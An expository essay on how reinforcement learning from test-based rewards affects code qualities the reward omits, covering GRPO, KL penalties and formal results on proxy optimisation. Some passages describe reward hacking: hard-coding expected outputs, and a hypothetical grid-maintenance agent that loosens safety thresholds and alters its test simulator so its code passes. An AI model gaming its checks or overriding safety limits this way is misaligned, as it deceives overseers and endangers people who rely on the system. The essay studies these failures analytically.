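# Neglect or sacrifice: what reinforcement learning does to qualities the reward leaves out

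## What can happen to a quality that the reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. For language models that write code, the score usually comes from running tests. A program that passes gets a reward of 1, and one that fails gets 0. People who use the code also care about its speed, readability, architecture and security, but these properties affect the score only if a test checks them. An omitted quality is a property that people care about but the reward does not measure.

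Suppose the task is to remove repeated values from a list while keeping the order. One program stores the values it has met in a set and walks through the list once, in six clear lines. Another compares every element with every earlier one, in nested loops that reuse the same variable names for different things. On a test list of twenty items both return the right answer at once, and both earn 1. On a list of a million distinct items the set-based program finishes in about a second, and the nested loops, in a slow language such as Python, take hours. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, start from the same gap: programs that pass the same tests can differ greatly in runtime, and a reward for correctness alone scores them equally. (A time limit in the test suite would reward speed up to the limit and no further.)

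How such a reward affects the share of slow, tangled programs depends on how the training works.

### How developers train a code model

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text and code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, lists GitHub and Stack Overflow among the sources. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues the training on chosen examples of tasks with good answers, and reinforcement learning comes last. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example. Reflection pretrained its open-weight model on 23.8 trillion tokens, ran a short SFT phase that mainly settled response formats and the syntax for calling tools, and then ran four weeks of reinforcement learning with more than 100 million sampled attempts.

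In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called the verifier computes the reward. In coding, the verifier is generally a test suite. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition for agents that repair software. The model receives a repository and a description of a problem, works on it with developer tools, and earns 1 if its final patch passes the tests and 0 if not. Some recipes add partial credit. In *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026), for example, a program that fails some tests earns the fraction it passes among the first ten.

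A common algorithm for turning these rewards into training is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, say eight.
2. The test suite gives each answer its reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
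4. An update to the model's weights makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of the eight programs pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The two passing programs get the same advantage even if one is fast and the other slow. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Wu and colleagues point out that this happens even when the attempts differ substantially in quality. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples others in their place.

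A pass/fail reward never favours a fast passing program over a slow passing one. It can still change how common slow programs are, because programs that pass may be slow more often, or less often, than programs that fail.

Many recipes also use a KL penalty to keep the model near the reference model, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty grows as the model's output distribution moves away from the reference distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, the coefficient β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Training favors a change only if it adds more reward than penalty, so the penalty should protect omitted qualities to some degree. An exact formula for the optimum shows how much.

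In practice, the protection from this penalty is often weak or absent. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* sets the penalty's coefficient to 0.001. *DAPO* drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its origin anyway, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops it because two models would not fit in the memory of its two GPUs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with the latest version of the model, which lets the model move further from its origin. Dropping the penalty can affect performance outside the rewarded task. In *APO* (2025), a model trained without it did better on a reasoning benchmark at most training steps but consistently worse on general benchmarks.

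Even so, *FIPO* (2026) cites an analysis in which reinforcement learning left the output distribution unchanged at over 98% of generation steps. This gives some reason to expect many defaults to survive, but it is not strong evidence that any particular quality will, since a single token can determine whether a program uses a set or a nested loop.

### Four fates and their signs

An omitted quality may simply stay at its default, the rate at which the reference model already shows it. This is neglect. It occurs when attempts with the quality and attempts without it earn the same reward on average, so that the upward and downward pushes cancel. Reflection's engineers, borrowing from population genetics, wrote the idea as an equation in the *Beam Model Technical Report*:

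$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

Here π is the share of attempts that show a behaviour, L is the log-odds of that share, κη is a learning constant set by the recipe, and g is the behaviour's reward advantage over the alternatives, measured in within-group standard deviations. Behaviours grow when g is positive, shrink when it is negative, and stay "frozen at their SFT prevalence" when it is near zero. After fitting κη on one run, the engineers could predict from measurements at step 0 whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The behaviours they mention are matters of conversational style, such as needless markdown formatting, so applying this result to slow or insecure code is an inference.

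The sign of neglect is that a quality stays at the reference model's level on the same tasks while the pass rate rises. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, saw roughly this pattern inside a small model learning arithmetic word problems. Internal features with almost no initial correlation with reward stayed close to their starting level overall, with some brief fluctuations, though the run lasted only 20 updates.

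*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) warns that a convention established by SFT and not covered by any reward "can disappear quickly even while benchmark reasoning improves". The convention in question was writing Indian languages in their native scripts, which the model did 93.5% to 99.1% of the time before reinforcement learning in one set of measurements. This warning is compatible with the frozen default, because a quality that the reward doesn't mention can still affect how much reward the model gets. If a model solved more problems when it slipped into English, for example, native script would have a negative g even though the reward never referred to it.

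A quality can also change because it is correlated with success. This is correlated change, which Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking. They compare it to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness, which within a few generations also had floppy ears and spotted coats. They simulated the effect with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A hidden variable, the answer's quality, determined the chance of reward. A separate trait had no influence on reward but was more or less common among the good answers. Under GRPO, the trait rose where the correlation was positive and fell where it was negative. In code, passing programs might have more comments because careful solutions in the training data were both correct and well commented. Training would then increase the number of comments, even though comments don't affect whether the tests pass.

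Sacrifice occurs when giving up the quality raises the reward. Suppose the model's attempts at a fast algorithm contain a bug 30% of the time and its nested loops only 10% of the time. The slow version then earns more reward on average, so GRPO shifts the model towards it. Hard-coding the expected outputs is an extreme case because it gives up everything about a program except its test results. The engineers at Reflection had a second model inspect passing solutions for such tricks and set the correctness score of any it caught to zero. Their reward also included a length penalty, which can discourage comments and defensive checks because they add tokens but aren't tested.

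Correlated decline and sacrifice look the same on a training curve, because in both the quality falls while reward rises. The equation that Soubki and colleagues use to track traits cannot separate them either, since it includes only the covariance between a trait and the change in each output's probability, not the cause of that covariance. One can tell them apart by imposing the quality, either by instruction or by adding it to the reward, and watching the pass rate, which should drop if the model had been sacrificing the quality and hold if the decline was only correlated.

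Finally, the algorithm itself can shift or narrow the outputs, even without a difference in reward to drive the change. *DAPO* reports that under plain GRPO the sampled answers to some prompts became nearly identical early in training. It attributes part of this to a cap on how far one update can raise a token's probability. With the usual setting, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but the cap doesn't limit a token at 90%, so it is hard for rare choices to become common. GRPO may also affect length. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites work that found a bias in GRPO towards longer responses, especially incorrect ones, and adds that nobody seems to have measured whether wordier reasoning leads to wordier code.

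Narrowing affects omitted qualities because it tends to favour whatever was already common. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a behaviour's gain per batch is proportional to its share of the attempts times its mean advantage. Suppose that on some task 40% of attempts are tangled code that passes, 10% are clear code that passes, and the rest fail. Both passing styles have an advantage of +1, yet by this formula the tangled style gains log-weight four times as fast, and the initial ratio of four to one widens. Clear code becomes a smaller share of passing programs even though it earned the same reward. In a real network the two styles share most of their parameters, so the effect may well be weaker than the formula implies. The signs of narrowing are that repeated samples become less varied and that the change goes away when developers alter the algorithm but keep the reward. The second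 sign appears in *DAPO*, where answers stayed more varied with a looser cap and the same reward.

### Why slow code is not yet evidence

We can't tell which of these things happened just from finding that a trained model writes slow code. The model may have written mediocre code before reinforcement learning, because pretraining teaches it to reproduce ordinary human code, much of which is slow, untidy or unsafe. Security is the clearest example. Kadam describes a study in which GitHub Copilot wrote 1,689 programs in scenarios built around high-risk weaknesses, and about 40% of them were vulnerable. Copilot dates from 2021, before RLVR became a standard stage of training, so reinforcement learning on unit tests is very unlikely to have caused the vulnerabilities. In another study in the same review, researchers gave Copilot situations in which human programmers had introduced a vulnerability,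 and it reproduced the flaw more often than the fix.

Comparisons with expert code have the same limitation. On the benchmark EffiBench, GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long to run as the human-written reference solutions. A typical programmer's code would probably be slower than those solutions too, so the gap doesn't show what reinforcement learning did. Measuring that effect requires running the reference model on the same tasks, with the same prompts and sampling settings, and comparing the two models' programs.

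Even then, the result depends on how one counts. Jing and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-32B with a correctness-only reward, then tested it and the untrained starting model on 306 performance-sensitive tasks, each with a simple baseline program to beat. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| | Starting model | After correctness-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, of all tasks | 34 of 306 (11.1%) | 153 of 306 (50.0%) |
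| Correct and faster than the baseline, of all tasks | 25 of 306 (8.2%) | 97 of 306 (31.7%) |
| No faster than the baseline, of correct programs | 9 of 34 (26.5%) | 56 of 153 (36.6%) |

Training nearly quadrupled the share of all outputs that were both fast and correct, although speed was not part of the reward. Among the programs that passed, however, the share that were slow rose by ten points. The rate among all outputs combines speed with correctness, so it can rise just because more programs work. The rate among passing programs removes that effect and is the better guide to what the model does once it can solve a problem.

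But it has its own weakness, because training changes which programs are in the pool. The trained model solved about 120 more tasks than its starting point, presumably harder ones, where any model may find it harder to write a fast solution. There are also only nine slow programs, so a rough 95% interval for the ten-point rise is wide, from −7 to +27. These figures are consistent with either sacrifice or plain neglect with a harder mix of tasks. Restricting the comparison to tasks that both models solve would remove much of the ambiguity. Jing and colleagues do this on a second benchmark for several of their speed-related rewards, but not for the correctness-only model.

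### What turns on the answer

If neglect is the cause, there is slack, meaning room to raise one quantity without lowering the other, so developers can improve the missing quality by adding it to the reward. If sacrifice is the cause, improving the quality means passing fewer tests, and somebody has to decide how many fewer to accept.

Both situations can occur in one system. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) compares rewards for coding agents trained from the same SFT starting point. It tracks how many tasks the agent solves at the first attempt and the precision of its verification, which is one measure of how well it separates correct code from incorrect. With a correctness-only reward, the agent solved 39.6% of tasks at a precision of 28.5%. Adding a reward for verification raised these figures to 40.7% and 38.4%, and finer credit for individual assertions raised them again, to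 43.0% and 41.7%. Up to that point, precision had improved without lowering the solve rate. When the researchers then reduced the weight on correctness, precision rose another 1.5 points, to 43.2%, but the solve rate fell 4.1 points, to 38.9%.

Further training keeps eroding a sacrificed quality for as long as attempts without it earn more reward, but it gives a neglected quality no reason to get worse, apart from any drift the algorithm itself causes. The pressure on a sacrificed quality stops on tasks where every attempt passes, because the advantages there are zero, but developers move on to harder tasks. Reflection, for example, removed tasks that a model already solved reliably and added a harder set of software problems late in the run. Theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, optimisation pushes an omitted attribute to its minimum.

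## Proofs that optimisation drives omitted attributes to their minimum

The theorems formalise an older worry. The computer scientist Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org, that a system optimising a function of many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". People may care a great deal about one of those variables. Russell likened this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

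Leaving a variable out of an objective does not by itself push that variable in any direction. Suppose a car's only instruction is to reach the airport as fast as possible. The instruction omits the traffic rules and the passengers' safety, and the car sacrifices both because breaking the rules and risking a crash save time. The instruction also omits the radio's volume, which can stay where it was because it has no effect on the journey time. In everyday driving, most of what people care about either goes along with arriving promptly or hardly changes, so the danger grows as the car moves further from everyday driving.

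The outcome also depends on how much the objective requires. Suppose a system runs a widget factory. Conventional methods make 10 widgets, efficient methods make 15, new inventions make 30, and taking over the world's widget industry makes 10,000. A system that maximises output chooses the takeover, whatever that does to everyone else, while one with a target of exactly 15 can run the factory efficiently.

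Even a modest target leaves some pressure if output varies at random. Let v be the output and let the reward be −(v − 15)². Its expected value is

$$-(E[v]-15)^2-\mathrm{Var}(v)$$

The first term reaches its maximum of zero once average output is 15. The second keeps improving as the system removes sources of variation, which might mean building spare capacity, then controlling suppliers, then keeping people from interfering.

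### The exchange argument

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved when such extremes must occur. They describe the world by L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), called attributes. A person values each one, so the person's utility U(s) rises strictly with every attribute. The person can't list them all, so they give the machine a proxy for U that depends on only J < L of them.

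The machine is limited by a resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, and by a lower bound bᵢ for each attribute. C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of the available resources. The machine moves the world continuously from a starting state through feasible states. In the long run, it brings the proxy to the highest value the constraint allows, or raises it without limit if no highest value exists.

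Theorem 1 concerns any continuous proxy that is strictly increasing in its J attributes. If the world settles at some state s\*, every omitted attribute k ends at its lower bound, s\*ₖ = bₖ. The proof is a short contradiction:

1. Suppose that an omitted attribute k ends above its lower bound.
2. Lower it by a small amount ε. Because C is strictly increasing, this frees some of the resource.
3. Spend what was freed on raising a rewarded attribute j by a small amount δ. The new state, s′ = s\* − εeₖ + δeⱼ, is still feasible (eₖ and eⱼ stand for one unit of each attribute).
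4. The proxy ignores k and rises with j, so its value at s′ is higher than at s\*.
5. But s\* was supposed to have the highest feasible proxy value, so k cannot have ended above its bound.

The theorem assumes that reducing the omitted attribute by ε always allows some positive increase δ in reward, however small, until the attribute reaches its lower bound. Under this assumption, it proves that a thorough optimiser will reduce the attribute to that bound. The argument doesn't depend on the optimisation algorithm or require the machine to be hostile to the attribute. The theorem can't establish whether the assumption holds in a particular case, such as whether making code slower allows better test results.

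Nor does an attribute at its lower bound have to be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since the rewarded attributes may be worth more than the lost ones. Theorem 2 identifies when the outcome is bad. For any utility level u, take the states that are both feasible and at least that good:

$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s)\ge u\}$$

Suppose this set is compact for every u, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Then, for any u, any incomplete proxy of the kind above and any omitted attribute, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or lower if the attribute's lower bound is below a certain threshold. Conversely, if this guarantee holds, the sets are compact. Loosely, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible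 or undesirable.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason for this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained per unit of resource used to increase it. They show that the sets are compact if three conditions hold: U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute; every sensitivity falls towards zero without ever rising; and the resource needed per unit increase in each attribute, ∂C/∂sᵢ, stays above some positive constant.

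The condition on the lower bound probably holds for some qualities of code but not others. A test suite with a time limit caps how slow a passing program can be on the test inputs, and unreadable code takes up hours of maintainers' time. A security hole can cost far more than the program was worth, so the harsher conclusion of Theorem 2 seems more plausible for security.

### Four attributes, two of them rewarded

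Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorems with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy covers revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being.

In a numerical example, revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two attributes start at about 6.78, so that the four squares sum to 100. No attribute can fall below 0, and the members of each pair move together.

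| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Sum of the rewarded pair | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 3.00 | 6.40 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 6.78 | 2.00 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Near the starting point, one more unit of revenue reduces diversity by only about 0.3 units. When revenue and diversity are both 5, the rate is one for one and utility is at its maximum. When revenue reaches 6.78, the rate is 3.4, so another unit of revenue would reduce diversity by 3.4 units at that rate. The last 0.6 points of reward reduce utility by 3.4. The reward rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the reward would not see that utility had peaked.

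Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found an eventual loss whichever two of the four attributes the proxy contained. The example shows how optimisation can leave people worse off than they began, but the loss is limited, whereas Theorem 2 allows unlimited loss. Even if diversity could go below zero, the optimiser would stop at zero, because a negative value would also have a positive square and use up the resource.

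### When the reward is a test suite

Theorem 1 requires a reward that can always increase, attributes that all draw on one limited resource, and optimisation that runs to completion. Reinforcement learning on test results meets none of these conditions exactly.

**A pass/fail reward saturates.** Once a program passes, giving up ε of its speed to improve something else, such as its handling of inputs that no test contains, doesn't raise the reward, so the theorem gives no reason for training to end at a slow program. In the recommendation example, suppose the reward stops rising once revenue and engagement reach 6 each. Diversity and well-being still have to fall from 6.78 to at most 3.74 to make room, but letting them fall further doesn't raise the reward.

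However, training raises an average over many attempts, which can keep rising until every attempt passes. The argument is therefore more useful when applied to a code model's overall behaviour than to a single program. The rewarded attribute is then the pass rate, and the omitted one might be the share of programs that use a fast algorithm. With the bug rates from the earlier example, the pass rate is 70% when every program is fast and 90% when none is. If those rates stayed fixed, complete optimisation would eliminate fast programs on such tasks.

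When both styles nearly always pass, the pressure is much weaker but not zero, because a pass/fail reward still favours reliability, much as the widget target favours low variance. At a 99% pass rate, about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one failure. If a group has exactly one failure, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 and each success +0.38. Training would therefore shift slowly from an elaborate optimisation that breaks once in a hundred attempts towards plainer code that never breaks.

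**The constraint may have slack.** If all four attributes of the recommendation system start at 3, their squares add up to only 36, and utility is 12. The system can raise revenue and engagement to 6.40 each without lowering the other two, which brings utility to 18.8. To increase the reward further, it has to lower diversity and well-being, as the theorem predicts, but utility still ends at 14.1, above the initial 12. A code model early in reinforcement learning may be in a similar position. In the experiment by Jing and colleagues, for instance, correctness-only training greatly increased the share of outputs that were both correct and fast.

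Some qualities may not draw on the resource. Replacing clear variable names with confusing ones doesn't change what a program computes, so it can't help a finished program pass the tests. In the theorem's notation, C doesn't depend on this attribute, so lowering it frees nothing, and it can end at any value. Clear names might even help a code model keep track of its own work during a long task. Optimisation would then favour clearer names, at least up to the point where they stop helping.

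The limit can also move. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell fix the set of feasible states in advance, but training changes what a code model is able to write. If the model learns to write the fast algorithm without the extra bugs, it no longer gains anything by avoiding that algorithm. It may not learn this, because a model that has already switched to nested loops rarely tries the fast algorithm and gets little practice with it.

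The theorem describes where an endless process settles, but training stops. It doesn't show how fast an omitted attribute falls, or even that it falls steadily. In the table, stopping at any point before revenue and engagement reach 6.78 leaves utility higher than at the start, and stopping when they reach 5 gives the best outcome available.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They first show that, under certain conditions, a fully capable optimiser does worse than an uninformed policy, comparable to an untrained network, unless its proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. They then penalise the agent for moving away from uninformed behaviour. For any limit on the proxy's information, however low, some proxy within that limit and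 some degree of optimisation pressure do better than the uninformed starting point, provided that some of the uninformed policies are really better than others. The proof shows only that a suitable degree of pressure exists, so a developer can't use it to work out when to stop.

The paper's example of going too far is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The example is hypothetical, but the agent makes the trade-off described in Theorem 1, with the safety margin as the omitted attribute. A less capable agent would be unlikely to manage either step.

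### Holding, wasting and trading

In Proposition 2, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that overoptimisation cannot occur if the machine keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value and the proxy equals true utility with those values held fixed. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. A KL penalty is an approximate way to hold the omitted attributes fixed, but it acts on the whole output distribution and not on named qualities.

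How much the restriction limits utility depends on slack. If all four attributes of the recommendation system start at 3, the restriction allows utility to rise from 12 to 18.8. From the starting point in the table it allows no improvement, because diversity and well-being already take up 92 of the 100 units and the other two attributes can't exceed a combined 4. Along with the bad trades, the restriction rules out the good ones that would have raised utility to 20. It is also hard to carry out, because the designer must protect attributes that nobody has listed.

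In Proposition 3, the person can switch the machine off but knows only that it will increase the proxy. The machine might raise a rewarded attribute at a tiny rate ε while reducing an omitted one at the rate 1/ε. The best worst-case outcome is therefore a gain of zero, which the person gets by switching the machine off immediately.

That result depends on the machine lowering omitted attributes even when this gains no reward, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then consider an "efficient" machine. It moves to a state only if no other feasible state offers at least as much proxy reward while keeping every attribute at least as close to its starting value and at least one closer. It therefore lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps to raise a rewarded one. Theorem 3 shows that such a machine raises utility near the starting state if the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities.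 In the recommendation example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). Revenue and engagement start with sensitivities of 0.25 and the other two attributes with 0.07, so rewarding the first pair is the right choice until all four attributes reach 5. The designer should then stop, because no further trade improves utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore recommend revising the proxy as the state changes. For code, developers would reward correctness while most programs fail, then add speed or security to the reward once those become scarcer. This would work only if they measured the omitted qualities throughout training.

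GRPO is closer to the efficient machine than to the destructive one, because it only neglects a quality that doesn't affect reward. But it isn't fully efficient, because correlated change and narrowing can both lower a quality even when the reward could have risen without that loss.

### When tasks compete for effort

Economists reached a similar result three decades earlier by asking how employers should pay people whose jobs involve several tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics of this kind of pay feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and give up on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

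In a version with two tasks, the teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking, at a personal cost c(t₁, t₂). The school can measure only the first, and pays α for each unit of it. The teacher adds effort to each task until the marginal cost equals the marginal pay, which is α for basic skills and zero for higher-order thinking. The effort on higher-order thinking needn't be zero, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without being paid extra for it. Now let the school raise α. The marginal cost of the unpaid task has to stay at zero, and this determines how effort on it responds:

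$$\frac{dt_2}{dt_1}=-\frac{c_{12}}{c_{22}}$$

Here c₂₂, which is positive, measures how quickly the marginal cost of the unpaid task rises with effort on it, and c₁₂ measures how quickly that marginal cost rises with effort on the paid task. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the standard terms: tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other (c₁₂ > 0), and complements if effort on one lowers that cost (c₁₂ < 0). Higher pay for test scores draws effort away from higher-order thinking if the two are substitutes, increases effort on both if they are complements, and leaves effort on higher-order thinking unchanged if c₁₂ is zero.

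An unpaid task gets no effort when it is a perfect substitute for the paid one. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a home contractor who finds effort equally burdensome whichever task it goes to. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of these unmeasured qualities. Any bonus for punctuality then moves all the contractor's effort to punctuality, since the same effort spent on detail earns nothing. On a fixed wage, the contractor willingly does a certain amount of work and divides it as the homeowner asks. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable.

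Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this lesson to reward design. They suggest that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed than its designers could provide, because the designers cannot reliably reward cooperation with other drivers. By the same reasoning, a weaker reward for passing tests could sometimes produce better code overall, but only if the omitted quality competes with passing.

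Because a language model doesn't get tired, any competition between qualities has to come from something other than fatigue. It may come from length, since a penalty like Reflection's lowers the reward when comments and input checks make a program longer. Speed needn't require more tokens. The set-based program for removing duplicates was only six lines long, so choosing it over nested loops needn't make the answer longer. The trade-off for speed is more likely to come from the risk of bugs, and its direction may differ from task to task, so only experiments can measure it.

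Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that competition between qualities is unavoidable. In their model, an AI agent divides a finite budget of effort among several qualities, but its evaluation doesn't cover all of them. Each quality depends on its own share of the effort, with diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it weights the evaluation by λ and the designer's true goals, which it has partly absorbed, by 1 − λ. They prove that an unevaluated quality never gets more effort than it would under the ideal division, and that the overall result is worse than ideal.

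The effect is less extreme in a simple numerical example than in Theorem 1. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one of them, with a weight equal to its true value. The ideal is to split effort equally. With λ at 0.5, the evaluated quality has a total weight of 1 and the other 0.5, so the agent spends 80% of its effort on the first and 20% on the second. The second quality gets less effort than is ideal but doesn't fall to its minimum, because the agent still gives some weight to the designer's goals.

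Wang and Huang say that no alignment researcher should deny their axioms. It is hard to deny that computation is finite, but the six-line program gives reason to doubt that every quality needs its own share of it. They accept that a quality can benefit from effort spent on a related one, but say that this only weakens the distortion as long as the relation is imperfect. They also compare the trained model with an ideal allocation, not with the model before reinforcement learning. A code model that wrote insecure programs at the same rate before and after reinforcement learning would therefore still count as under-investing in security, even though the training had not made its code less secure.

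## What a KL penalty preserves and what it does not

A KL penalty keeps a trained model's output distribution close to its reference model's, but the trained model can still lose a particular quality. The exact optimum under the penalty shows which features of the reference model remain.

### The optimum

Take a single prompt. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference model writes program y, and let r(y) be the program's reward. Training with a KL penalty looks for the distribution π that maximises

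$$J(\pi)=E_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, credit Korbak and colleagues with pointing this out for language models in 2022, and trace the formula itself to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof, which amounts to this:

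1. Rearrange the formula to get log π_ref(y) = log π\*(y) − r(y)/β + log Z.
2. Substitute this into the divergence, which becomes KL(π‖π\*) + E[r]/β − log Z.
3. Substitute that into J. The two reward terms cancel and leave J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).
4. Z doesn't depend on π, so J is highest when KL(π‖π\*) is zero, which happens only at π = π\*.

The optimum therefore multiplies each program's probability under the reference model by a factor that depends only on the program's reward. Two programs with the same reward get the same factor, so the ratio between their probabilities does not change. If the reference model writes one correct program three times as often as another, so does the optimal model.

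### The effect of a pass/fail reward

With a reward of 1 or 0 there are only two factors, one for all passing programs and one for all failing programs. If the reference model passes at rate p, the optimal model passes at rate

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

The distribution within each group does not change. If half of the reference model's passing programs are fast, half of the optimal model's passing programs will also be fast.

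The share of all programs with some quality Q can still change, because the passing group grows. Write q_pass and q_fail for the quality's share in each group. The overall share is p·q_pass + (1 − p)·q_fail before training and p′·q_pass + (1 − p′)·q_fail afterwards, so the change is

$$\Delta Q=(p'-p)\,(q_{\mathrm{pass}}-q_{\mathrm{fail}})$$

Suppose training raises the pass rate from 20% to 90% on a task where failing programs are fast more often than passing ones, perhaps because fast algorithms are harder to get right.

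| | Reference model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 20% | 90% |
| Fast, of passing programs | 50% | 50% |
| Fast, of failing programs | 70% | 70% |
| Fast, of all programs | 66% | 52% |

The overall share of fast programs falls by 14 points, which is the 70-point rise in the pass rate times the 20-point difference between the groups. This is a correlated change, and it disappears when one counts only the passing programs.

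The result depends on the passing programs having exactly equal rewards. If a length penalty lowers a well-commented program's reward by 0.02, then at β = 0.04 the optimum shifts the odds against that program by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.6. At β = 0.001 the factor is e^20, or nearly 500 million. A small β makes the model very sensitive to minor terms in the reward.

The result also holds only for one prompt at a time. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of two tasks. The reference model passes the easy one 80% of the time, and 80% of those passing programs are fast. It passes the hard one 5% of the time, and 30% of those are fast. If training raises both pass rates to 95% without changing the fast share within each task, the fast share of all passing programs drops from 77% to 55%, only because more of them now come from the hard task. The same shift toward harder tasks among passing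 programs may explain the slow programs in the experiment by Jing and colleagues.

### The price of giving up a quality

The formula sets the probability of each program separately, which no real network can do. In the earlier example, the model's fast programs contain a bug 30% of the time and its nested loops 10% of the time. If it starts out writing each style half the time, the optimum removes the buggy programs of both styles and keeps the rest, so the fast share only falls to 35/80, or 44%. To reach that optimum, a network would have to avoid writing the particular fast programs that fail. If it can't do that, it can still pass more often by writing fewer fast programs of any kind. This is sacrifice, and a KL penalty prevents it only if the penalty outweighs the reward from the extra passes.

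The minimum cost is easy to calculate. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, show that when outputs fall into two separate groups, the divergence is a sum of one term for the balance between the groups and further terms for changes inside each. None of these terms can be negative. Changing a quality's share from a to b therefore costs at least

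$$b\log\frac{b}{a}+(1-b)\log\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

For a cut from 50% to 10%, this comes to 0.37 nats, which the penalty multiplies by β. At β = 0.04, the value used in DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, the penalty is 0.015, so the cut increases the reward net of the penalty once it adds more than about 1.5 percentage points to the pass rate. At β = 0.001, the value used in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, the threshold is about 0.04 points, or four more passes in 10,000 attempts. In the example with the bugs, the same cut adds eight points.

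A model that can adjust only how often it uses each of the two styles has its own optimum, which the formula gives when each style's pass rate is used as its reward. The table shows the fast style's share at that optimum, starting from 50%.

| Pass-rate lead of the slow style | β = 0.5 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 50% | 49% | 27% |
| 1 point | 50% | 44% | 0.005% |
| 5 points | 48% | 22% | practically 0 |
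| 20 points | 40% | 0.7% | practically 0 |

A β of 0.04 protects a quality well if giving it up gains almost nothing, but hardly at all if the gain is 20 points. Protecting fast code in the last row takes a β of about 0.5, which also holds back the pass rate. At that β, a model that starts at a pass rate of 20% would reach only 65%, even with an ideal network.

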